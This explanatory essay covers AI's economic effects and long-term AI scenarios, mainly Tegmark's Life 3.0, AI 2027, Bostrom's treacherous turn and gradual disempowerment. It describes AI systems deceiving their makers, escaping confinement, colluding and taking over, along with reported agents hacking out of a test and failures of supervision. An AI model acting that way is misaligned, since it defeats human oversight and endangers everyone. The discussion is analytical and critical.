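People who own enough land, shares or computing power don't need wages. In the example with 1,000 sites, the site owners collect 900 units an hour. A 10 per cent tax on that rent would raise 90 units. If workers received this on top of the 5 units they still earn, they would be back to 0.95 each. Society could therefore easily afford to keep everybody as well off as before.

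Without some such arrangement, cheap production might not help much. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) considers an economy in which machines make some goods very cheaply while land and good locations stay scarce. If people spend less on the cheap goods, they have more money to bid for the same homes, and rents rise. Families that rent may then lose much of what they saved on those goods, while homeowners gain from the higher rents or at least avoid them.

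In his slides, Korinek proposes using part of the extra output to compensate workers. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing out the income from it. These schemes look affordable if AI produces anything like the growth in the models, but it is much less clear that governments would adopt them.

### The intelligence curse

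Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that governments would. They argue that modern states build schools, hospitals and fair courts partly because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. A state that gets its money from AI companies would lose that reason. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

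Drago and Laine think this also undermines the hope that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but a government that no longer needs skilled workers has less reason to pay for schools. They also think that a country which taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, the average OECD country got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from taxes on companies, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent from oil.

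The "curse" has not affected all oil states equally. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and were both under long-lived autocrats. In Oman, deaths of children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes. Eibl and Hertog think that how rulers use the money depends on what they believe they need to do to stay in power.

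Democratic governments need votes, and people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Pensioners pay little tax on earnings and can't threaten to strike, but democratic governments spend a great deal on them. Norway also shared its oil wealth widely, through a state fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception but point out that it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and that few countries are as well governed.

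The worry is stronger if AI also weakens democracy. Workers can now pressure a government by striking. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". Thompson and colleagues add that the shareholders of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power. Other writers extend the argument from the state to culture and the whole economy, and call the process gradual disempowerment.

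Norway's example suggests that it matters when a country decides who will share in the income from AI. Voters can bargain for a claim on that income while employers still need them. If they wait until wages have collapsed, they may have to rely on the goodwill of the people who own the machines.

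## The long-term scenarios in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story in which a few people own the only superintelligent machine. Almost everybody else depends on their goodwill without knowing who they are, and most are quite happy with the result. Tegmark asks readers whether they would want such a future, then describes twelve ways the next 10,000 years could turn out, with or without superintelligence.

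### Three stages of life

Tegmark defines life as any process that can retain its complexity and make copies of itself. In the excerpts from *Life 3.0* on sive.rs, he divides life into three stages according to how much of itself it can design. He calls a living thing's body its hardware, and its knowledge and habits its software.

Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, has to evolve both its body and its software. Bacteria come to swim towards a new kind of food because the ones that happened to do so had more descendants. Life 2.0 still evolves its body but designs much of its software, so a person can learn Portuguese in a couple of years. Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well. The boundaries between these stages are loose, and Tegmark suggests that mice are Life 1.1, because they learn but can't pass much of it on, and that people with pacemakers and artificial knees are Life 2.1.

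This definition doesn't require cells, so an AI system that could build copies of itself would count as alive. Tegmark also thinks intelligence could go far beyond the human level. By his figures, the laws of physics allow computers 10³³ times as powerful as those of 2017. If computing power doubled every two years, reaching that limit would take about 110 doublings, or 220 years.

In 2017 Tegmark wrote about Life 3.0 mostly with enthusiasm. The study guide SuperSummary quotes him describing it as "the master of its own destiny, finally fully free from its evolutionary shackles". But it matters a good deal whether people become Life 3.0 or only build it.

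### How the Omega Team takes over

The Omega Team is a secret group inside an AI company. Its AI, Prometheus, is still worse than people at many things, but the team has made it very good at programming AI systems. They did this because they believe Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, and they think that if they don't do it first, somebody less idealistic will.

The team switches Prometheus on at nine o'clock one Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall it has reached version 10. The team then needs money, so it starts with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs anonymously, such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can do about half the types of job well enough to pass for a person. Every dollar the team spends on renting computers brings in more than two, usually within eight hours, so its money doubles three times a day.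 The team caps its earnings at about $1 million a day to avoid attention.

Computer games would earn far more, but they have to run on customers' own machines, and the team fears that Prometheus could escape in the code. Films are safer to release, so the team sets up a media company and sells animated series for 49 cents an episode. Within three months the company is earning more than $100 million a day. The team uses fake suppliers in remote cities, and real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus, to hide where the films come from.

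The team then moves into physical products. Prometheus writes research reports, and the team gives them to scientists it has hired in several places, telling each group that colleagues elsewhere did the work. Within two years the team has the best computer hardware in the world and keeps it for Prometheus. Companies that the team secretly owns sell better batteries, solar panels and drugs. Their robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and shops.

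The team averts a possible revolt among those workers by spending part of its profits on hiring them for community projects, such as looking after old people and building parks. It can easily afford this because the poorest half of the world had been earning about 4 per cent of global income, so another 4 per cent would double their income.

The team also runs news channels without advertisements and at a deliberate loss. At first it uses them only to earn trust, mainly by exposing real scandals. In divided countries it owns a channel for each side. About two years after switching Prometheus on, the team starts to persuade viewers. It shows films about accidental nuclear war, puts likeable characters from enemy countries into popular series, and offers courses in which each video shifts viewers' opinions a little and makes them want to watch the next.

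Parties around the world then win elections on seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Many voters would like at least some of these for their own sake. Together the policies shrink the state, and the team's companies take over the work it gives up. The companies pay for an international charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget eventually exceeds that of all governments combined. By the end the Alliance is in effect a world government, and coups and uprisings have removed the few dictators who held out. Bostrom calls a world order with a single highest decision-maker a singleton.

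The mechanism is clever because each step funds the next and gives most people something they want, so there is never a good moment to resist. But the story depends on tax inspectors, journalists and rival companies all failing to find out who owns a large part of the world economy. It also requires that nobody else builds anything like Prometheus for years, while in reality several companies are competing to build such systems.

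Tegmark allows for some of the delays that slow new technology, such as clinical trials for the team's drugs. But he assumes that Prometheus can work out most results in advance, so the engineers only have to learn its findings. If Prometheus had to test samples to discover how a new material behaves, as people do, the technological part of the plan would take much longer.

### When the plan goes differently

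Tegmark ends the story before readers learn what the team wants to do with the world. In his fourth chapter, he considers several ways events could go differently.

One scenario is totalitarian rule by the people who own the AI. The team's methods would work just as well for worse people. Anyone who owned the news, the schools and most of the jobs could give orders instead of persuading people, and would have machines to enforce those orders.

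In another scenario, Prometheus breaks free. The team keeps it off the internet and reads its output only as messages and documents. The team runs Prometheus's software inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For transcription jobs, they put in one sound file, take out one text file, and then wipe the memory. But they also build data centres from blueprints that Prometheus has drawn up down to the smallest detail, and take its advice on whom to bribe. To escape, Prometheus might only need an engineer to build something she didn't fully understand.

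A confined AI might try to escape regardless of its goal because, as Bostrom argued, most goals are easier to reach with more resources and fewer restrictions. expanding.mind's *Life 3.0*, an online outline of the book, lists the escape routes as manipulating people, hacking, and deliberate release by someone.

Tegmark also thinks a fast takeoff makes it easier for one group to take over the world, while a slow one makes many competing powers more likely. If a rival had built its own Prometheus a month later, it could have undercut the team's films and exposed the team's companies.

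Tegmark thinks a world of many powers needn't last. His argument uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. People often gain by giving some power to a higher authority that punishes cheats, as citizens do with a government. Over history, people have coordinated over larger and larger distances, and Tegmark thinks a world under a single power would now probably be stable too. Even if it would be, that doesn't show how likely such a world is to come about.

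People might also try to keep up by merging with machines, either as cyborgs, which are part human and part machine, or as uploads, which are people's minds running as software. But according to Tegmark, most AI researchers and neuroscientists guess that engineers will build superintelligence without copying the brain, just as they built aeroplanes without first building mechanical birds. Uploads would then arrive in a world that already had far cleverer inhabitants. He thinks those inhabitants might find an uploaded person about as interesting as we find a simulated mouse.

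### The twelve outcomes

The fifth chapter describes twelve scenarios that the world might eventually settle into. Tegmark attaches no probabilities to them, and SuperSummary's *Life 3.0* rightly describes them as a way to get readers thinking about what they want. Tegmark thinks that people who ask only what will happen are treating the future as already decided.

The scenarios differ in whether superintelligence exists, who is in control, whether people survive and whether they are content. The table mostly follows the one-line definitions in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for Tegmark's institute. The last column is partly guesswork, because people want different things.

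| Scenario | Superintelligence? | Who is in control? | Do people survive? | Are they content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, several | Nobody; all respect property rights | Yes | Probably, while their rights hold |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | The AI, openly | Yes | Mostly |
| Protector god | Yes | The AI, in secret | Yes | Mostly |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, only one | People, except that the AI blocks any rival to itself | Yes | Some, but progress has stalled |
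| Enslaved god | Yes | The people who confine it | Yes | Depends on those people |
| Zookeeper | Yes | The AI | Some do | No |
| Conquerors | Yes | The AI | No | – |
| Descendants | Yes | The AI, in the end | No | Yes, until they die out |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | People | Yes | Mostly |
| 1984 | No | A surveillance state | Yes | Many are not |
| Reversion | No | People, without modern technology | Yes | Some |
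| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | No | – |

In the benevolent dictator scenario, an AI runs the Earth and divides it into sectors, including a knowledge sector, a party sector, religious sectors with strict rules and a traditional sector where people grow their own food. Some rules, such as the ban on harming others, apply everywhere. Anyone who breaks the rules goes to a prison sector for retraining or is killed instantly. This would suit many people, but they would no longer have much say in humanity's future.

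The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only job is to prevent anyone from building another. It otherwise interferes as little as it can. The zookeeper is a superintelligence that keeps some people alive as we keep animals. Innovation Vista, a website that sorts the scenarios, puts this scenario among those in which a friendly AI chooses to live with us, which is odd because the people in it feel like zoo animals and hate being kept this way.

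In the egalitarian utopia there is no property, everyone has a guaranteed income, and people have little incentive to build a superintelligence, though one curious person might build one anyway. In the reversion scenario people go back to living rather like the Amish. In the self-destruction scenario they kill themselves off before anyone builds a superintelligence, perhaps with nuclear or biological weapons.

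The descendants scenario is the gentlest form of extinction. AI systems look after people extremely well while a worldwide one-child policy phases them out. Each generation would be about half the size of the last, so eight billion people would dwindle to the last few in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. They would think of the machines as parents think of brilliant children. But Tegmark thinks that a universe full of machines that felt nothing would be a "meaningless waste of space", so people would have reason to worry if they could not tell whether the machines felt anything.

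One scenario can also turn into another. An enslaved god that escaped might become a conqueror or a zookeeper, depending on its goals.

### Would property rights protect the weak?

In the libertarian utopia, people live peacefully alongside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences because they all respect property rights. The scenario is attractive because nobody has to give one ruler control of the world, and people can go on living much as they do now. Landowners could live well on rising rents, though people without land or shares would need some other income.

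History gives this hope some support. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for keeping liberal institutions through the arrival of advanced AI. It notes that Marx saw real forces pushing wages down and concentrating wealth, and concluded that a crisis was coming and society had to move beyond capitalism. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and inequality is lower. LawAI credits much of this to property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government.

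But factory owners in Marx's time needed workers, who could strike. Superintelligent machines might not need people for anything.

Machines could also come to own most of the economy without breaking any law. Tegmark describes how this might start with a self-driving car that holds its own insurance policy. If it can do that, it might also be allowed to own money and invest it. If machines owned 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 per cent a year while people's grew by 5 per cent, the machines would own more than half after 35 years. People would be more than five times as rich as before, but they would depend on a much more powerful group continuing to obey the law.

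The machines would have some reason to obey a law protecting human property, because they would need property rights among themselves. If one machine seized a family's farm, another might fear for its data centre. But this protects people only if the machines see them as fellow owners. European settlers in North America often respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

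InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (October 2026) reports a similar example that Tegmark gave in an interview. In it, robots decide to cover California with data centres and want to demolish people's houses. If the residents try to stop them, the robots may see them as an obstacle and justify what they do next as self-defence. Property rights would probably protect people only as long as people, or machines loyal to them, could enforce those rights.

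### A god that hides and a god in a cage

The protector god makes people much safer, and as happy as it can without taking away their feeling that they control their own lives. It intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. It might make sure a mechanic notices a crack in an aeroplane's wing, but it wouldn't announce a cure for every cancer.

The AI would have to allow any suffering it couldn't prevent without revealing itself. It would let a child die of leukaemia that it could have cured, so that everybody else could go on feeling independent. Religious believers have long struggled with the same problem in explaining why God allows suffering. The feeling of control would also be at least partly false, as it is for the people who watch the Omega Team's news. Tegmark wants people to choose their future, but they can't choose or reject a ruler they don't know about.

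An enslaved god is a superintelligence that people confine and put to work. The appeal is that people would get all the benefits of superintelligence and stay in charge. According to SuperSummary, Tegmark wrote that some AI researchers aim for this by default. He has found it attractive himself. MIT News quotes him telling the Guardian that building and controlling superintelligence "could be the greatest empowerment moment in human history".

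But the prison would have to hold for a very long time. If it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. The guards could make it safer by restricting the AI more tightly, but it would then invent less for them. Tegmark thinks an enslaved god would produce less advanced technology than a free one. A country losing a race might therefore be tempted to loosen the restrictions.

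Even a perfectly confined AI would be only as good as the people who controlled it, so this scenario has the same weakness as the Omega Team's rule. Confining the AI may also be cruel. Slave owners used to claim that slaves were inferior beings, and Tegmark thinks people might excuse enslaving a machine by saying that it has no soul or consciousness. That could be true, but its owners would have a strong motive to believe it even if it were false.

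Publishers Weekly also pointed out in its review that Tegmark calls for research on how to control superintelligent machines while admitting that controlling them will be almost impossible.

### Conquest without hatred

In the conquerors scenario, AI takes control, decides that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of us by a method we don't understand. The AI need not hate us. Tegmark compares us to ants in a valley that an engineer floods to build a hydroelectric dam, though she has nothing against ants.

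Hardly anyone wants this to happen, but some people think machines should take over from us. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported that Tegmark named one of them, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who sees replacement by AI as the next step in evolution. Tegmark said that he was on "Team human" and would fight for his one-year-old son's right to a meaningful future. People who welcome a successor would presumably prefer the descendants scenario to this one, but they would have to explain how much a graceful human exit matters, since the machines inherit the Earth in both.

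The comparison with ants has a weakness, because people are building AI systems and can try to train them to care about us, whereas ants neither built nor trained the engineer. Even a little concern might be enough, since a superintelligence with the whole solar system to use could leave us the Earth while giving up little. But an AI that cared about us only a little, or in the wrong way, might put us in a zoo. It is also impossible to check whether the machines' method of killing us would work, because nobody can say what that method would be.

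### Preventing it for ever

In the scenario Tegmark calls *1984*, after George Orwell's novel, a human-run surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently prevents superintelligence. Humanity survives and no machine rules it. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone might reasonably prefer this scenario.

Tegmark objects that the ban would have to cover the whole world. If only some countries gave up a technology that could transform the world, the others would gradually become rich and powerful enough to take over. He concluded that giving up technology broadly would be workable only if a global totalitarian state enforced it. This objection also applies to the reversion scenario. Longtermists add that such a state, if it lasted for ever, would be an existential catastrophe because it would destroy most of humanity's prospects, even without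 killing anyone.

Tegmark now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, which seems to conflict with this argument. He would presumably answer that he wants to ban only superintelligence and keep the rest of AI. Nextgov reported that he compared it to human cloning and bioweapons, which countries have banned without becoming police states. The precedent is real but imperfect, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

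### How readers received the book

*Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the New York Times general best-seller list, and Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018. Stuart Russell, reviewing it in *Nature*, expected to have no strong disagreement with its premise, and Elon Musk recommended the book. Neither was entirely neutral, because Russell had co-written the 2014 article on superintelligence with Tegmark and Musk had given money to Tegmark's institute.

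The Wall Street Journal's reviewer thought it noble but naive to ask the public which future it wants. The Omega story tends to support this view, because the public in it never gets to choose. Kirkus Reviews found Tegmark's solutions to mass unemployment unconvincing.

In *Prometheus Wired*, a review for the New Left Review, Impett complained that the book had more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, let alone its role in global capitalism. He also thought Tegmark had no interest in the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the prelude, in which Prometheus keeps redesigning itself all day and Tegmark never explains what it changes. The complaint about capitalism is less fair to the prelude, which is largely about who owns the machines and what the owners do with the profits.

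### From optimism to the "suicide race"

In 2018 Tegmark told VentureBeat that asking whether he was for or against AI was like asking whether he was for or against fire. He was optimistic that people could create an inspiring future if their wisdom grew faster than the power of their technology. People had made mistakes with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher, he said, but they would have to get superhuman AI right the first time. He called this safety engineering, and said nobody had accused NASA of scaremongering when it worked through everything that could go wrong before sending people to the Moon.

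Five years later he was much gloomier about whether anybody was doing that engineering. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared the threat to an asteroid heading for Earth and complained that people were responding with denial, mockery and resignation. He was already calling the race to AGI a suicide race.

He repeated the phrase in November 2024. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024), he warned that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species". This goes further than his book, which treated an enslaved god as possible. But he still had some hope, because he expected the United States and China to impose safety standards.

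In Epoch TV's *Max Tegmark* (June 2025), Tegmark said that "we're much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than to figuring out how to control it. If he is right, companies that aim for an enslaved god may well end up with one of the scenarios in which the AI is in charge.

### The Compton constant

Arthur Compton calculated that the chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere was slightly under 1 in 3 million, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site relaying the Guardian's account. That is about a ninth of the limit that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to him, though both figures are tiny.

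Tegmark wants AI companies to do a similar calculation before they release a superintelligence. He and three of his MIT students proposed calling the result the Compton constant. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him defining it as "the probability that we will lose control over" a superintelligence. He thinks that if several companies agreed on a method and calculated the constant, the results would create political pressure for safety rules.

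His own figure is 90 per cent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The figure draws on research with his students into how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. The research suggests that supervision fails more often as the gap in ability grows.

This is a much weaker basis than Compton had. Physicists could work out how much energy the reactions would release and how quickly it would escape, using laws that had already passed many tests. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. To extrapolate from today's AI systems to a far more capable one, Tegmark has to assume how large the gap in ability will be, how the supervisors will work, and that nobody will invent a much better method first. Different assumptions could give a much lower number. The 90 per cent figure is best read as his judgement, with some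 experimental support.

Tegmark's estimate is also conditional on someone building a superintelligence. Someone who accepted it, but saw only a 50 per cent chance of that happening this century, should put the chance of losing control to a superintelligence at 45 per cent. People might survive that loss of control, under an AI that acted as a benevolent dictator or a zookeeper. InternetUA reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at over 10 per cent. His estimate is of extinction and Tegmark's is of losing control, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

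The proposal doesn't depend on Tegmark's number, however. If a company calculated the risk at 1 per cent, that would still be 30,000 times as high as 1 in 3 million.

### The interviews of 2026

By October 2025, Tegmark was calling for urgent action against superintelligence itself, speaking to the radio programme The World for *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). The following July, OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had hacked their way out of a test and broken into other companies' systems. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark called this a canary in the coal mine. He said the incident hadn't done enormous harm but showed that AI systems could now pursue goals in the world.

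President Trump had just said that whoever wins with AI is going to win. Tegmark replied that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, and so will the rest of the world. He argued that the smarter species tends to dominate, citing the local zoo, where humans keep other animals in cages. But one planet's history is a small sample, and zoo animals had no part in designing humans, whereas humans would have a part in designing a superintelligence.

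He also described a paper he co-authored that measured how close AI systems were to AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. The remaining abilities could be much harder or much easier to add, so a score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that a little over half the work is done. He didn't give his own date for AGI, but he said that most company leaders expected it within about two years, though some thought it wouldn't happen for five.

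In the interview that InternetUA reported that autumn, Tegmark called superintelligent AI a new species because it can maintain its complexity and copy itself, which is almost how he had defined life in 2017. Robots, he said, could clear land, build factories and make more robots. He asked whether people would still be in charge of the Earth after that and, if not, why they should agree to it. He complained that people who are sure humans will stay in charge never explain how humans would control billions of cleverer, faster machines.

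That autumn he also told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that loss of control had already happened. As Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* reports the interview, he was mostly talking about the companies rather than a machine that nobody can stop. He described a Greek tragedy in which Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google all understand the danger but carry on because they don't trust one another. He had given the Omega Team the same motive in 2017. He now thinks that real executives can't stop by themselves and that the rest of the world has to help them.

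## Scenarios from other longtermists, and why they give the far future such weight

Tegmark's twelve scenarios mostly describe where the world might end up, while other writers focus more on how it could get there. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes one AI system taking over the world. *AI 2027*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published online in April 2025, is a story with a dated timeline and two endings. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing their influence without anybody seizing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses a century's worth of technological progress happening in a decade.

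| Scenario | Mechanism | Speed | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single takeover | An AI system improves itself until no rival can resist it | Takeoff in anything from hours to a few years | Close rivals, a slow takeoff, or somebody noticing |
| *AI 2027* | Two countries race to automate AI research | Under three years to superintelligence | Slower research, or a decision to stop using a suspect system |
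| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions replace people and stop responding to them | Probably decades | Laws that keep people in charge, if most countries adopt them |
| A century in a decade | AI does most research, and governments can't keep up | About ten years | Slow experiments and factories, or early preparation |

Not all of these writers are longtermists. MacAskill is one and helped coin the word, and Moorhouse has written an introduction to the subject. Bostrom made the main argument for longtermism years before it had a name, and the label comes mostly from other people. *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* don't depend on longtermism, because the disasters they describe could happen to people alive today. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, argued in 2022 that people who expect a catastrophe in their own lifetimes don't need a theory about future generations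 to want to prevent it.

### One system, or two, take over

Bostrom explains the speed of an intelligence explosion with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improving the system further

If the effort doubles while the next improvement becomes twice as hard to find, the rate of progress stays the same. But once an AI system does most of its own design work, each improvement also adds to the effort, so progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises at least as fast.

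Whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead. If the project is six months ahead and takeoff takes a week, it will have a superintelligence before its nearest rival has begun its own takeoff. If takeoff takes five years, a rival that starts six months later will have plenty of time to copy the leader's methods or steal its software.

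In Bostrom's story, the AI system becomes better than its makers at designing AI, makes its plans in secret, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Until then it behaves well, because its makers would retrain it or switch it off if it didn't. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". If he is right, the makers could learn little from years of good behaviour about what the system would do once it was strong. They might still catch it in other ways, such as by studying its internal workings, and they would have the best chance before it was much cleverer than they were.

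Bostrom's story is less convincing now that several companies have models of similar ability, since one system could get far ahead of the others only if takeoff were very fast. *AI 2027* suggests that rival systems might instead make a deal with each other.

"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any person, and the company's safety team finds signs that it is secretly working against them. Somebody leaks the news, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

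In the race ending, they do, because they fear that China will overtake them. Agent-4 designs a successor to be loyal to it, and that successor soon advises the government and runs much of the economy. The successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts Agent-4 off and brings in outside researchers. They go back to an older model and build new systems whose reasoning people can read. This produces an aligned superintelligence, but a small committee controls it, so the happier ending depends on that committee's goodwill, much as Tegmark's prelude depends on the Omega Team's.

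Because the story has dates, people can check it. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities such as benchmark scores had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the story, while most of the less measurable predictions were on schedule. The story has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, that would take about 35 months and happen in March 2028.

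That is a good result for such an aggressive forecast, even considering that the forecasters graded their own predictions. But the predictions for 2025 were mostly about AI getting better at things it could already partly do. They hardly test the later, more important steps, in which an AI system deceives its makers and then defeats them.

The forecasters' own dates have also moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, said in late 2025 that he expected AGI around 2030. By November 2026, after new measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research, his baseline scenario put the intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. Mowshowitz thinks many people changed their forecasts too much in response. He also warns against treating 2027 as a test that believers pass or fail, since even when forecasts are well judged,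 the event comes later than the midpoint half the time. He is right, but for the same reason we can't judge much from one event about how good a forecaster is.

Kokotajlo doesn't want the story to come true. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that he, his *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen and four others had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Their proposal would slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries.

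### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to do more and more of the world's research, and estimate that the research effort AI could supply is growing more than 500 times as fast as the effort people supply. Even if this only made technology advance ten times as fast as it does now, governments would have to deal with the results ten times as fast, whether or not any AI system seized power.

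The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States used one. If technical progress had been ten times as fast, the gap would have been under five months. Governments would have had to work out what nuclear deterrence meant in that time, while making decisions no faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a series of problems like this, including new weapons, machines that might be conscious, and claims to territory in space.

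An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these problems, but some of the decisions would come before anyone could ask its advice. For example, if a company had already claimed most of the useful resources in the solar system, advice about how to share them would come too late.

The main doubt, as with weapons, is that real-world testing takes time. AI can work on a drug faster than anyone, but a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Tenfold progress therefore seems much easier in software than in medicine.

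MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at more than half, and think it could easily start in the next ten years. They argue for preparing now because much of the preparation would waste little if the explosion never came, and anybody who waits for certainty will be too late. That is a strong argument for modest measures, such as training officials to understand the technology, but a much weaker one for measures that require large sacrifices, such as giving up the benefits of advanced AI for twenty years, because the case for those depends heavily on how likely the explosion is.

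### Losing influence without a takeover

Drago and Laine's intelligence curse is about governments that no longer need their people's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the economy, the state and culture together. People now influence institutions partly by voting and shopping, and partly because institutions can't run without them. Once AI does their work, people lose the power to withhold it, as in AI-enabled coups, and their votes may not be enough by themselves.

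Suppose AI systems draft a country's tax law. They do it well, so each year the law becomes a little longer and harder for people to follow. After twenty years, members of parliament can still vote against it, but they need an AI system to explain it to them. They have lost most of their power, even though nobody has rebelled or lied.

Trouble in one area can spread to another. People who lose their wages might ask the state to protect them, but the companies that have replaced them will have more money for lobbying. The companies might also own AI systems that write the news and could persuade people that they don't need protection. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI, and could end in an existential catastrophe.

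Because the process is slow, people have time to notice and object, but there may never be an obvious emergency to make them act. Any one company or country that insisted on using people would also fall behind the rest. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want international coordination and much better measurements of how much influence people still have.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. Companies need customers, stable electricity supplies and peace to build data centres, and they might not get them if half the population were unemployed and furious. The process would then stall, although what stopped it could be unpleasant too.

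### Should people hand over control on purpose?

In late 2026 a dispute began in the AI industry about whether people should deliberately give up control, even to an aligned superintelligence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described what he saw as an unspoken agreement that they would. He did so in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views rather than the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money better than people can, even people helped by AI. Its managers only slow it down, so competition gives them a strong reason to give up control. If this happened everywhere, people would no longer be running the economy.

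Some people would welcome that, as Mills (2026) describes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. Similarly, they say people ought to drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

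Scott Alexander has gone further, saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit" (quoted in Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*). His position is strong because it requires full alignment. A fully aligned AI would want what is good for people and would know better than they did how to achieve it, so people who overruled it would usually make things worse.

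Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would get the chance to consent. The comparison with cars has another problem. Statistics can show who drives best because everybody agrees that fewer crashes are better, but people disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety, or how much to tax the rich, and statistics can't settle those disagreements. Even perfect predictions of each policy's results would not give a machine the right to choose between them.

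Mills reported, from unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which sounds very like Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario. The company replied that it trains its Claude model not to undermine human oversight.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him saying that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. In the longer extract in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says people have always claimed that autocrats make better decisions, and argues that the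 answer to that claim "applies word for word against governance by AI". He is happy for AI to do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but distinguishes these from governing.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the 2023 slide had full corporate approval. He also thinks the "top AI executives" who criticised Anthropic in Mills's report were largely repeating OpenAI's line. The two companies compete fiercely, so each has a reason to make the other look sinister.

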